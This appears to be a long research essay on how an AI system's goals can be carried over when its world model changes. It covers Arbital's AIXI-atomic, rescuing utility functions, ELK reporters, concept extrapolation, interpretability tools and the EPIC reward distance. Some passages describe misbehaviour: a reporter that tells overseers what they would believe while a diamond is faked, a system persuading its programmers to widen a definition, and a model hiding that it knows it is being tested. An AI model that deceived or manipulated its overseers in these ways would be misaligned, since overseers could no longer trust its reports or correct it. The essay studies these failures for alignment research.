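An advantage of counting both isotopes is that the successor agrees with its predecessor about every individual stone, since the predecessor would have counted the carbon-13 stone as 100 units of diamond. De Blanc's translation map φ would give the same result if it matched both isotopes to the old model's carbon. But the predecessor would have valued the stone without knowing how it differed from others, and people sometimes change such valuations when they learn of the difference. In 1863 the French mineralogist Alexis Damour showed that jade, which people had treated as one stone, is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Dealers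 still call both jade, but they pay much more for fine jadeite.

Arbital raises the same question about carbon-14, which is chemically like carbon-12 but has two extra neutrons. It is also radioactive, and half of it turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. A successor that wants diamond to exist in a million years therefore has a reason to avoid carbon-14, even if it counts as carbon, while one that cares only about next year does not. The old goal might never have specified a date, because the date mattered less in a model without radioactive decay.

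Designers can also settle such a question without noticing. One of Arbital's suggestions is to find carbon in an unfamiliar model by searching for its structure. The sample description specifies six each of three kinds of smaller thing, with bonds to four similar clusters. If the smaller things are electrons, protons and neutrons, it fits carbon-12 but excludes carbon-13. Arbital offers the description as a way to locate carbon, not as a view about which isotopes matter.

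When a description matches several things, a system could optimise for a weighted mixture of them. With equal weights on the two isotope rules, pure carbon-13 diamond would be worth half as much as pure carbon-12 diamond, which nobody may have wanted. Arbital prefers that the system ask its programmers. But the concept "programmer" may also need rebinding, since a system that expects programmers to consist of carbon atoms may find only quantum fields. The system might also try to influence the answer. If "diamond" means whatever the programmers will say it means, the system would benefit from persuading them to include graphite. To remove this incentive, Arbital proposes treating a category's boundaries as a historical fact that the system's later actions can't change.

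### An agent that cares only about basic atoms

De Blanc gives an example of a concept disappearing after an agent has translated its goal into it. The agent's utility depends on temperature. It learns that the movement of atoms determines temperature, so it can calculate its utility from atoms. Then it adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new ontology may not include them at all.

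Arbital describes a similar case in a thought experiment called AIXI-atomic. Unlike AIXI, this agent considers only simulated universes made of classical atoms, roughly as physics described them in 1900. Its designers can therefore write a function that measures the amount of diamond in any universe it considers. To simplify the problem, Arbital assumes that the classical laws include whatever extra rules they need to match the programmers' observations, and that the agent can predict its webcam data from the simulated light that reaches the webcam.

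At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It assigns each atomic universe a probability, based on its prior and on how well the universe predicts the sense data so far.
2. For each possible action, it calculates how much diamond to expect over some fixed period, averaging over the universes by probability.
3. It takes the action with the highest expected amount.

Suppose this agent runs in the real universe and sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. None of the universes it can consider has nuclei or quantum fields as basic parts. The simplest one that fits the results is the kind described earlier, a classical universe with a giant computer that simulates quantum physics. The agent concludes that it probably lives in such a universe and tries to make diamond outside the simulation. It places no value on real diamonds, because it takes them to be part of the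 simulation.

An agent that believes in nuclei can behave exactly the same way. The earlier diamond maker, which was 99.9% sure of the nuclear world, also chose its actions only for their effects in an atomic one. Arbital therefore describes AIXI-atomic as caring only about carbon that is a basic part of the universe. An observer comparing the agent's goal with another's couldn't tell from its choices whether it disbelieves in nuclei or believes in them but doesn't care about them.

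Intuitively, the agent should move to a nuclear model and reinterpret "carbon atom" as a nucleus with six protons. Arbital says that there isn't even a candidate formula for doing this. That seems too strong, since de Blanc's map is at least an attempt at one. But the map couldn't help AIXI-atomic, which never adopts a second model to translate into.

### Rescuing the utility function

Yudkowsky proposes that if X turns out to consist of Y, then by default one should value Y as one valued X. Arbital calls this principle "rescuing the utility function". The name echoes "saving the phenomena", the rule that a new scientific theory must still account for old observations. For example, astronomers who put the Sun at the centre of the solar system still had to explain why it appears to rise.

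The main example is a person who values warmth in the world itself, not just the feeling of it. Scientists then show that heat is the kinetic energy of particles moving at random. The person imagines these particles, feels no warmth at the thought, and concludes that the universe contains no real heat and therefore nothing of value.

According to Arbital, human emotions attach to an inborn picture of the world, in which warmth is basic, and not to pictures learned from physics. The person's lack of feeling therefore reflects human psychology and doesn't show that heat is unreal. Arbital recommends that the person form a habit of imagining warmth whenever they think of fast-moving particles. If they preferred a warm summer to a cold winter before learning any physics, they will still prefer it afterwards.

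The principle is normative, so it needs an argument. Arbital compares an agent that has stopped caring about warmth with an agent that values disordered kinetic energy. Both are consistent, and neither has a reason to become the other. The argument for rescue is meant for someone who is still confused, and it relies on the intuition that ending up valuing nothing would not be sensible. AIXI-atomic isn't confused in this way because its utility function already specifies what to do, so the principle gives it no reason to change.

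It can also be unclear which version of a value to rescue. Suppose the person once believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and built a moral theory on the goodness of caloric. The closest thing to caloric in modern physics might be electricity, but it would be strange for someone who loves warm summers to start valuing electricity instead. Arbital suggests going back to the feeling about warmth that came before the mistaken theory and attaching it to kinetic energy.

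Going back to the feelings behind a moral theory is less attractive if the theory didn't depend on a factual mistake. Arbital gives the example of Alice, who believes in private property and then realises that her body constantly exchanges atoms with the air. She could keep her theory and accept that the atoms she owns keep changing, or she could start again from her feelings about ownership and reward. Arbital leaves open which theories deserve rescue. An AI system with a handwritten formula may have no earlier feelings to return to, so going back further would mean asking what the programmers meant by the formula.

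A commenter on the article objected that the feeling of heat is basic and kinetic energy is only a model of it, since theories of physics change while the feeling stays the same. A goal about the feeling would survive any change in those theories. But it has the same weakness as a goal about camera images, because an agent could achieve it by producing the feeling without warming anything.

### Chimpanzees and mirror images

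Heat is easy to rebind because kinetic energy corresponds closely to the ordinary idea of heat. The concept of a person is harder. Arbital describes someone who values persons as whole things and then learns that minds have parts, such as regions of the brain and particular abilities. A chimpanzee has some of these parts. It can plan and feel empathy, but it has a smaller frontal cortex and lacks recursive language, which is the ability to build phrases inside other phrases.

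People who agree on the facts could still define "person" differently. One definition could require planning and empathy, while another also requires recursive language. Both cover typical human adults, but only the first covers chimpanzees. Under the rescue principle, the parts of a person should inherit the person's value, but the principle doesn't specify which parts are enough. A designer who rewrites "person" in terms of brain regions, perhaps only so that a successor can find people in its model, is also deciding how much chimpanzees matter. The definition could also affect the status of human infants, who don't have recursive language yet.

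Values also determine which changes to an object matter. A LessWrong discussion, *Implications of automated ontology identification*, compares turning a diamond into its mirror image with doing the same to a pet dog. The diamond would be as good as before. The dog's organs would all work, but it would starve because many of its molecules would have the opposite handedness from those in food. An owner who knew nothing about molecular handedness might call the mirrored dog healthy and find nothing wrong in an autopsy a few days later. A system trained on such people's answers to factual questions would have trouble learning that mirroring harms a dog while rotating it does not. According to the discussion, the system would have to know what people value about the dog, so concept extrapolation, the extension of a concept to new cases, would require information about values.

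Another participant replied that a definition doesn't have to cover every case. A system could call difficult cases ambiguous and choose plans with clear outcomes. For example, it could make sure nobody is burning in a volcano without deciding, for every possible arrangement of molecules, whether it is a person. A diamond maker could avoid the isotope question by producing only natural diamond.

This would leave designers with far fewer decisions to make, but some would remain. Chimpanzees already exist, so a system whose plans affect them has to decide how much they are worth. The system would also need to recognise which cases are ambiguous, and the mirrored dog doesn't look ambiguous.

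### Which values survive a better ontology?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has argued that many human values may not fit well into much more sophisticated ontologies. For example, someone who thinks betting is bad might learn that every action under uncertainty is a kind of bet. In his view, human values developed from rough rules for satisfying inborn drives, and such rules tend to rely on messy concepts that a better theory replaces. The betting example is not very convincing, because someone who understands risk better can still distinguish roulette from buying groceries. People also kept valuing each other after learning that human bodies are made of atoms.

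Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes a process that could change an agent's values even when its old concepts remain usable. In value systematization, the agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader value. Utilitarianism is Ngo's clearest human example. Utilitarians start with moral intuitions much like other people's but come to care mainly about maximising welfare. This gives them answers where their earlier intuitions were unclear, but commits them to some conclusions most people reject. Ngo describes a trade-off between simplicity and *conservatism*, which means preserving existing values and goals.

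In this account, a value is simple if the agent can state it with concepts it already uses to predict the world, so "doing what God wants" is an odd value for an agent that doesn't believe in any god. Ngo expects even a superintelligent system to have concepts at many scales, so "human flourishing" might be almost as simple for it to represent as "power", which gives some reason for optimism about human values. The process could still produce dangerous goals. For instance, a system trained to form emotional connections and to appear trustworthy might systematise these values into gaining influence over people. Training could also narrow a value. A system that values resources in general might come to value only money if it encounters no other resource. Ngo acknowledges that the account is speculative.

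A commenter objected that Ngo had confused changing a value with translating it to a more abstract level. The commenter said that an agent with several levels of description values a high-level state *h* at *U*′(*h*) = E[*U*(*l*) | *h*], where *l* is the more detailed state. Suppose an agent values only the prosperity of two people, Alice and Bob, at 1 each. In a strong economy Alice has a 90% chance of prospering and Bob a 70% chance, so a strong economy is worth 1.6. In a weak economy the chances are 50% and 30%, so it is worth 0.8. The agent therefore promotes economic growth, but only for the sake of Alice and Bob. If they moved to another country, it would stop caring about the local economy. An agent that had systematised its concern into a value of general prosperity would keep promoting growth, even through a policy that ruined both of them.

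Ngo replied that a high-level concept can change the lower-level concepts it builds on. Before Darwin, people had a vague idea, mixed with theology, that organisms were well fitted to their environments. Darwin's theory changed what "fitness" meant. Similarly, a person with separate rules against lying and against causing harm may not know what to do when the rules conflict, or what counts as a lie. The person can use a broader value to decide both questions.

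The commenter then imagined an agent with a perfect world model, which would never need to redefine a concept but would still translate its values between levels. This example seems to separate translation from systematisation correctly. Translation is enough where the old value already gives an answer, while systematisation adds answers that the old value did not contain. A successor that has systematised its predecessor's values may have a clearer goal, but calling that goal a translation of the old one would be misleading.

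*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) argues that competition would work against agents that keep a narrow goal. An agent that wants paperclips has to translate "paperclip" into each new ontology, which puts it at a disadvantage against agents that value intelligence or power directly. The essay also cites researcher Jessica Taylor's view that an agent's beliefs and values don't separate cleanly, so improving its beliefs tends to change its values too. It doesn't estimate how much effort translation would take. An agent that wants diamonds might need little, because any system that does chemistry needs a concept of carbon anyway. The essay acknowledges that an early winner might lock in a narrow goal. Its thesis would lose support, it says, if increasingly capable models kept their training targets through major changes of ontology.

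### How much is a matter of fact?

Whether a successor has kept its predecessor's goal is partly a factual question. If each new state *x* lies inside a single old state *s*, we can check whether the successor values *x* as much as the predecessor valued *s*, after allowing for a change of units. A successor that counts both carbon isotopes passes this test, and one that counts only carbon-12 fails. A weaker test is whether the new values within each old state average to the old value. Both successors pass this test when the isotopes occur in their natural ratio.

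The facts don't determine which test to use. The stricter test favours continuity, but it would require a successor to value jadeite and nephrite equally and forbid the arborist who wanted the seeds of the orange from caring who gets them. Designers who choose the weaker test accept that the successor may disagree with its predecessor about individual cases. Once designers have chosen a test, whether a particular successor passes it is a factual question.

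Neither test applies to cases to which the old goal gave no value. These include physical states the predecessor couldn't describe, and borderline cases such as the chimpanzee if the predecessor's concept of a person never settled them. Giving these cases a value extends the goal, and two successors can extend it differently without either being wrong about the old goal.

How much designers have to decide also depends on what the successor can do. A successor that handles only natural diamond never has to choose between isotopes. If it learns to separate them, the choice affects every diamond it makes, and the predecessor's behaviour provides no evidence about which isotope the predecessor would have preferred.

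## Can a successor be made to answer in its predecessor's terms?

De Blanc's procedure uses the structure of two models to work out a translation map between them. A designer could instead train the successor to answer questions in its predecessor's terms. The successor would plan with its own concepts, and someone could ask it how much diamond, in the old sense, a plan will produce. The old utility function could then score the answer without modification.

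The Alignment Research Center studies a version of this problem in which humans question an AI system. It describes the core difficulty as learning to map between the system's model of the world and a human's. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that an AI system operates to protect a diamond. The system's *predictor* takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then looks for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people.

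Some plans lead to footage of a safe diamond only because someone has swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera. A predictor that forecasts this footage correctly must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state. Information that a system has but does not show in its output is called *latent knowledge*. To extract it, Christiano and his co-authors consider training a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

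### Two reporters with the same score

People can provide reliable training answers only for cases they understand. The training set therefore consists of easy cases, in which a weak AI system operates the vault and any tampering is obvious.

Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. The human's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. Training could produce either of two reporters:

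- The *direct translator* searches the predictor's variables for the diamond, checks which of the human's locations contains that point, and reports it.
- The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor, works out what a person would conclude from them, and reports that.

Let *s* be the predictor's internal state and *v*(*s*) the actions and footage it contains. The translator answers *T*(*s*), and the simulator answers *H*(*v*(*s*)), where *H* is the judgement a person would make. The training labels are also *H*(*v*(*s*)), because people wrote them after watching the footage. In the easy cases used for training, people are right, and the translator is too if the predictor is accurate, so *T*(*s*) = *H*(*v*(*s*)). The two reporters therefore give identical answers to every training question and score the same on any measure of error.

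| What happens | Camera shows | Person's answer: diamond there? | Translator | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open theft | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| Swap for an obvious fake | Obvious fake | No | No | No |
| Swap for a perfect fake | Diamond | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |

The translator and the simulator give different answers only for the perfect fake, and nobody can put that case in the training set with a correct label. Labeling mistakes also favor the simulator. If people mislabel 5 of 1,000 training cases, the translator has a measured error rate of 0.5%, while the simulator reproduces the mistakes and matches every label.

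### Attempts to rule out the simulator

Christiano and his co-authors look for a better method by playing a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter and a "breaker" describes a case where it could fail. They reject a proposal after a single plausible failure because they want a method that keeps working however capable AI systems become.

One proposal is to have a human operator tamper with the vault and then write the labels. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who never thinks of that flaw will answer wrongly, and so will a reporter that simulates the observer. But a reporter that simulates an ideal observer, who checks all 100 flaws, will match the operator's labels and still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

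AI assistants could teach people more physics, but the predictor might gain knowledge during training faster than people could learn it. People could also adopt whatever world model best predicts the footage, but that model might have no variables for diamonds or robbers. In that case, they could label only the footage and would again have to look for a translation.

Another approach is to penalise a feature that only the simulator has. A simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator needs only definitions of the concepts in the question, so a penalty on complexity seems to favour the translator. However, these definitions get longer the further the predictor's concepts are from human ones. If simulating a person takes a billion parameters, the penalty would favour the simulator over any translator that takes more than a billion.

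A penalty on computation is more promising, because a translator can reuse conclusions that the predictor has already reached, but it could still favour a reporter that takes shortcuts. Suppose a robber disables the camera perfectly before deciding whether to steal the diamond. The predictor can immediately predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, but it needs more computation to work out whether they will be right. A reporter penalised for computation could therefore report what people will believe without working out whether it is true.

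ARC's *ELK prize results* discusses proposals to reward reporters whose answers vary more or respond to changes in the predictor's state. A bad reporter could earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers. If the footage leaves a 10% chance of theft, the reporter could say "stolen" in a random tenth of such cases, whether or not a theft occurred.

These counterexamples show that the methods could fail, but not how often they would. The 2021 report expressed optimism about making significant progress within a year, and uncertainty about whether mismatched ontologies made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

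### When the predecessor asks the questions

The same argument applies if a predecessor questions its successor. *H* is then the predecessor's judgement from its sensor readings, and the easy cases are the ones it judges correctly. Suppose the predecessor identifies diamond by hardness and clarity, and someone shows it a silicon carbide crystal treated to pass both tests. Its concepts are adequate for the question, since half the crystal's atoms are silicon, but it can't detect the silicon. A successor that represents the crystal's electrons could. A translating reporter would say the crystal is not diamond, and a reporter that simulates the predecessor would say it is.

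Running a predecessor costs far less than consulting people, so as an extra test, developers can give it the same sensor readings as the successor in thousands of difficult cases and compare its answers with the reporter's. If the two always agree, even in cases where the predecessor is probably wrong, the reporter is probably simulating it. Disagreement is weaker evidence of translation, because a reporter that answers partly at random would also disagree. Having a predecessor available also has a disadvantage, because a successor that already contains a copy of it could simulate it with little extra machinery.

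Later experiments support the assumption that AI systems have latent knowledge. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work on "quirky" language models, which researchers had trained to give wrong answers in certain contexts. Linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a network's internal activity, could recover the right answers even when the models gave wrong ones. The paper's own method trains a second persona inside the model to report what the first leaves out.

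*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead trains a model under evaluators of varying quality, so that it will answer in use as it would for an ideal evaluator. This should discourage the model from imitating any one evaluator, but it might still learn to imitate the best one available in training, much like the reporter that simulates an observer who checks all 100 flaws.

The probing experiments are also easier than the case ARC worries about. The experimenters knew the right answers, so they could tell whether a probe worked. Their models had learned from human writing, and the questions were about things that humans have words for.

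### What a guaranteed translator would have to know

The LessWrong essay that introduced the mirror-image dog discusses what would follow if someone solved the problem. It describes a hypothetical method that takes a predictor and a set of easy cases labelled by people, and produces a reporter that answers a yes-or-no question. The method guarantees that the reporter never answers yes when the true answer is no, and that it answers yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

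Someone could apply such a method repeatedly:

1. People label the easy cases.
2. The method produces a reporter that says yes in at least one new case. The first guarantee ensures that this answer is correct.
3. People add the new case to the labelled set, train another predictor and start again.

If the true answer is yes in 100 cases and people recognise 60 of them, they need at most 40 successful rounds to find the rest. This assumes that people can keep finding predictors whose internal computations help with a new case, and the essay does not prove that the process always finds every case.

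If it does, the resulting reporter also answers questions that seem to depend on values. In the essay's example, the organisers of a paragliding event distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. When an experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence, they had to decide how to classify this pilot based on what they wanted the distinction for. The essay's puzzle is where the reporter could have learned about anyone's purposes, since people had labelled only factual cases for it. The essay argues that designing the reporter to stop before such cases doesn't remove the puzzle, because the reporter would still need to know a concept's purpose to recognise that the concept no longer serves it.

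Commenters replied, as described above, that a system can leave ambiguous cases undecided. If the true answer about the foreign pilot is undefined, the first guarantee doesn't apply. One commenter noted that the essay's assumption becomes stronger as the set of cases grows. A method could plausibly answer every clear case, but it is much less plausible that it could answer cases whose meaning depends on human purposes, so it is unsurprising that assuming it can leads to strange results. Another commenter expected the process to stop at some intermediate set, which would at least include everything that follows logically from the training answers.

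This reply seems right about most of what ARC wanted. The treated silicon carbide is clearly not diamond, even though the predecessor can't distinguish the two. Christiano and colleagues consider only questions with similarly clear answers.

The essay tentatively suggests that its argument would survive a much weaker safety guarantee. But errors would accumulate over many rounds. If each round independently had a 1% chance of accepting a false yes, the chance of getting through 100 rounds without one would be about 37%. Later reporters would also be trained on the false answers accepted earlier.

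### Choosing between several extensions

A system could also propose several meanings for an old concept instead of settling on one. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Armstrong describes *model splintering*, in which the features that define a goal stop occurring together. His response is *concept extrapolation*, which means extending the old concept to the new situation. Sometimes there is only one reasonable extension, as when a car is painted a new colour, but the everyday concept of temperature has at least two, the physicist's quantity and the feeling of heat.

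Armstrong's main example is a system that learns from pictures of faces. Every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it, every unsmiling face has "sad", and the system gets a reward for the happy pictures. It could be learning to value smiles or to value the word. The difference doesn't matter until the system can write "happy" on an unsmiling face. A system that extrapolates concepts would detect that the two features no longer always occur together and form a candidate reward for each. Designers could then choose between the rewards, or the system could ask which one to use.

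The number of candidates depends on what the system encounters. In another experiment, images show either a zero above a zero or a one above a one. People see the top digit and the bottom digit as the two features, but any curve in either digit would also be enough to sort the images. If new, unlabelled images show a zero above a one, the useful candidates are the top digit and the bottom digit, but images of digits with mismatched left and right halves would make different candidates useful. Similarly, the diamond maker would have no reason to ask about isotopes until its model distinguished them.

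Armstrong lists several ways to choose between candidate goals, including asking people, taking the simplest, and excluding any that reward tampering with the signal, but it is not yet clear which works best. If a system learns from videos of happy people, the goal "videos of happy people" fits the training data perfectly. Armstrong expects "happy people" to be among the next-best candidates for any system with a good world model, well ahead of goals about share prices or the moons of Jupiter. If so, excluding the first candidate might bring the system close to the intended goal. Armstrong believes this strongly but has not proved it.

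No theory shows that concept extrapolation must succeed or that it must fail. Armstrong's favourite example of success is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. But the people who now call this a success already hold the extended concept. Some signers of the original statement might have called the extension a change of values.

### Keeping the predecessor as judge

A developer who wants the earlier view could preserve the predecessor and ask it. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), on how institutions might keep the same values for millions of years, suggests starting a fully reset copy of the original system whenever a new situation leaves its values unclear. The copy has had no chance to drift, and the institution tells it only what it needs to make the judgement. Other systems do the everyday work and follow its verdicts.

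Since the explanation could influence the verdict, Forethought suggests briefing several copies in different ways. Some copies can comment on how to brief the others, and all can then discuss the decision. To counter random drift, an institution can take a majority vote among systems with slightly different backgrounds. If each of five systems has an independent 80% chance of judging correctly, the majority is right about 94% of the time. However, copies of one predecessor all start with the same concepts, so if one misses a distinction, the others are likely to miss it too.

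Developers could also drop the judge and keep only its ontology. The successor would describe each plan's predicted outcome in the old terms, and the old utility function would score the description. This keeps the method of evaluation constant but relies entirely on the successor translating accurately.

Either arrangement can handle some plans that the predecessor doesn't understand. Suppose the diamond maker's predecessor has a world model that contains only classical atoms, and its successor plans to fuse helium into carbon and press the carbon into diamond. Elements never change in the predecessor's model, so it can't describe the fusion. It can still describe the result, a certain number of carbon atoms in a diamond lattice. The old utility function can score this result as long as the predecessor accepts a prediction that is impossible in its own model.

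A plan to make diamond from carbon-14 is more misleading when described in the predecessor's terms, because the description seems complete. The predecessor would approve of the diamond because the description omits its decay. The successor can correct this by also describing later outcomes, including the nitrogen that gradually replaces the carbon. The predecessor has a concept of nitrogen, so it can take the loss of carbon into account. This correction would not work for a new property that never affected anything the predecessor could describe.

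Neither arrangement can evaluate a plan that turns matter into the interior of a star, because the old model can't describe a star's interior. A score based on the closest classical description would depend on what the successor considered closest. Developers could teach the predecessor nuclear physics, but it would then have to decide what "carbon atom" refers to, so the judge itself would be doing the rebinding. If copies of the predecessor with different teachers reached the same verdict, that would be some evidence that the verdict came from the original goal. If they disagreed, the goal probably didn't determine the verdict.

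Forethought's most cautious option is to avoid situations that the original values can't judge clearly. At the extreme, an institution could halt all technological progress, though this might stop it from leaving Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable. Under a milder rule, a successor could still fuse helium into carbon but couldn't interfere with stars.

### Turning internal activity into text

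All these methods depend on accurate information about what the successor expects to happen. Researchers have recently built tools meant to get such information from a model's internal activity without relying on its answers. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activity as input and answer questions about it. An activation oracle is therefore similar to ARC's reporter. In one test, the oracle revealed a secret word, such as "tree", that the other model had to help a user guess without saying it.

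*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle could reconstruct the text that the other model was reading and answer from the text alone, much as the human simulator answers from camera footage. The secret-word game is a better test because the word doesn't appear in the text. But *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that further training on activity from models with secret words can leave an oracle unable to detect particular concepts.

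A *natural language autoencoder* is a pair of language models trained together (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). One turns a model's internal activity *h* into a text *z*, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the text. Both are trained to make the reconstruction as close to *h* as possible, so nobody has to write questions and answers about the activity. Anthropic used the tool to audit its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested, but its output didn't mention this. The auditors confirmed their findings with other methods.

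This training doesn't reward a description for matching what people would believe, but it doesn't directly reward truth either. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a sentence can contain enough information to identify a pattern of activity while explaining it wrongly. Suppose the first model always writes "ruby" for diamond and "pearl" for graphite. The second model can learn this code and reconstruct the activity perfectly, although every description is false. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) examines what a good reconstruction score indicates about the individual claims in a description.

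Measurements by Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, suggest that the concern is justified. They gave a separate language model only the descriptions from four autoencoders that Anthropic had released, and it picked the true continuation of the original text from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time. Yet more than 75% of the claims in the descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the original text. A description from one of their own autoencoders gave a singer whose real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell the name Kristopher Ellis, among others. The test may be too strict in some cases, since it would also count a correct description of a thought that the text doesn't state as unsupported, but this doesn't explain the invented names.

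Lek and his co-authors also trained autoencoders on three open models and found that unsupported claims and badly written text became more common as the reconstructions improved. Their alternative training method, which rewards a description for narrowing the range of possible activity, limited the increase in unsupported claims and kept most of the useful information.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested for latent knowledge more directly. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. It did better with descriptions of its own activity than with the text itself for almost every wording of the questions. Additional training on checkable claims reduced false statements, but longer training made some other results worse. None of their changes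 helped the autoencoder identify when a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer.

A second approach, the Jacobian lens, gives single words instead of sentences. It uses one linear map at each layer of a network to read out the concepts represented there. An improved version by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, more reliably finds the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning. Like the autoencoders, the lens produces words from an existing vocabulary, so it can only approximate a concept that has no word.

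Developers increasingly need such tools because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Anthropic's interpretability team has found that translating internal activity into text is tractable, and the company's production monitors build on these tools, but the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A developer who reads in such a translation that a successor expects a fake diamond would have good reason to investigate, but could not conclude that the diamond is real just because no translation mentions a fake.

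## How is the difference between two goals measured once they share a set of states?

Once a designer has translated a predecessor's goal into the successor's states, both goals assign numbers to the same states, and the designer can measure how much they differ. The methods come from reinforcement learning, which trains a system to collect as much reward as possible. The goal there is a *reward function* *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), which gives a number to each *transition*, a move from state *s* to state *s*′ by action *a*. A utility function over states becomes a reward function if each transition is assigned the utility of the state where it ends. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Its value is the expected total reward from following it, with a reward *t* steps away multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1.

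Developers usually compare reward functions by training a system on each and watching what it does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple case where this fails. A user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the system has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The system goes to A, as the user wants, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least favourite. Comparing the two reward functions directly would reveal the difference before A became unreachable.

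### Why subtraction misleads

Subtracting one reward function from the other and adding up the gaps can give a misleading measure of how much two goals differ. The gaps can be enormous even if the goals differ only in their units, as when one measures diamond in grams and the other in atoms. The gaps can also be tiny when the goals are opposed, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues point out in *STARC* (2023). For example, a reward of 0.001 per gram of diamond and a penalty of 0.001 per gram differ by only 0.002, but the reward favours making diamond and the penalty favours destroying it.

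Bonuses can also change the rewards without changing which policies are best. Designers often add them to speed up training, for example by rewarding a robot for getting closer to its target. In *potential shaping*, the designer chooses a number Φ(*s*) for each state and adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 when the diamond maker's furnace is hot and 0 when it is cold. Heating the furnace then brings a bonus of 9, and letting it cool brings a penalty of 10. If it cools one step after being heated, the discounted penalty is 0.9 × 10 = 9, which cancels the bonus. If it stays hot forever, the penalty is 1 per step, and the discounted penalties 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … also add up to 9. Every policy that starts with a cold furnace therefore has the same value as before. If the furnace starts hot, every policy's value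 falls by 10, so their order doesn't change.

### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues designed a distance that ignores both rescaling and potential shaping. They named it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. The first step, *canonicalisation*, converts each reward function to a standard form:

*C*(*R*)(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + E[γ*R*(*s*′, *A*, *S*′) − *R*(*s*, *A*, *S*′) − γ*R*(*S*, *A*, *S*′)].

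*S* and *S*′ are states and *A* is an action, all drawn at random, so E[*R*(*s*, *A*, *S*′)] is the average reward for a move that begins in *s*. In the furnace example, the reward for every move that begins with a hot furnace includes the same −10. The average includes it too, so subtracting the average removes it. The term with *s*′ removes the bonus for arriving in a state, and the last term removes any constant that remains.

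The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms and converts it to the *Pearson distance*, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 if the two forms rise and fall in exact proportion and 1 if they are exact opposites. Unrelated goals have a correlation of 0 and a distance of about 0.71, so a distance of 0.7 means that two goals are almost uncorrelated, not that they are 30% alike.

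EPIC can detect differences between goals that don't yet affect behaviour. Gleave and colleagues compare two reward functions on a grid of nine squares. One of the functions includes a "cliff" with a penalty of 4. If every move succeeds, the same route is best under both. If the floor is slippery, the best policy for the cliff reward takes a detour, accepting a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of falling. The EPIC distance between the two functions is 0.27, but someone who only watched behaviour on a floor that wasn't slippery would conclude that the goals were the same.

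### Which states count

Calculating a correlation requires choosing a weight for each transition. Gleave and colleagues call these weights the *coverage distribution*. The diamond maker example shows how much they matter. Suppose the successor distinguishes four states: carbon-12 diamond, carbon-13 diamond and two kinds of other matter. The predecessor counted both isotopes, so its translated goal is (1, 1, 0, 0). The successor wants only carbon-12 diamond, so its goal is (1, 0, 0, 0). There is no shaping to remove, so the Pearson distance is enough.

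With equal weights, the two goals have means of 0.5 and 0.25, variances of 0.25 and 0.1875, and a covariance of 0.125. The correlation is 0.125/√(0.25 × 0.1875), or about 0.58, which gives a distance of 0.46. The table compares this distance with those from two other weightings that each put half the weight on diamond.

| Weighting | Carbon-12 diamond | Carbon-13 diamond | Other matter (two kinds) | Distance |
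|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 25% | 25% | 25% each | 0.46 |
| Natural mixture of isotopes | 49.45% | 0.55% | 25% each | 0.07 |
| Natural mixture reversed | 0.55% | 49.45% | 25% each | 0.68 |

The two goals look nearly identical in one row and almost unrelated in another. Natural proportions mislead when the successor can separate isotopes, because it can reach states that were rare before.

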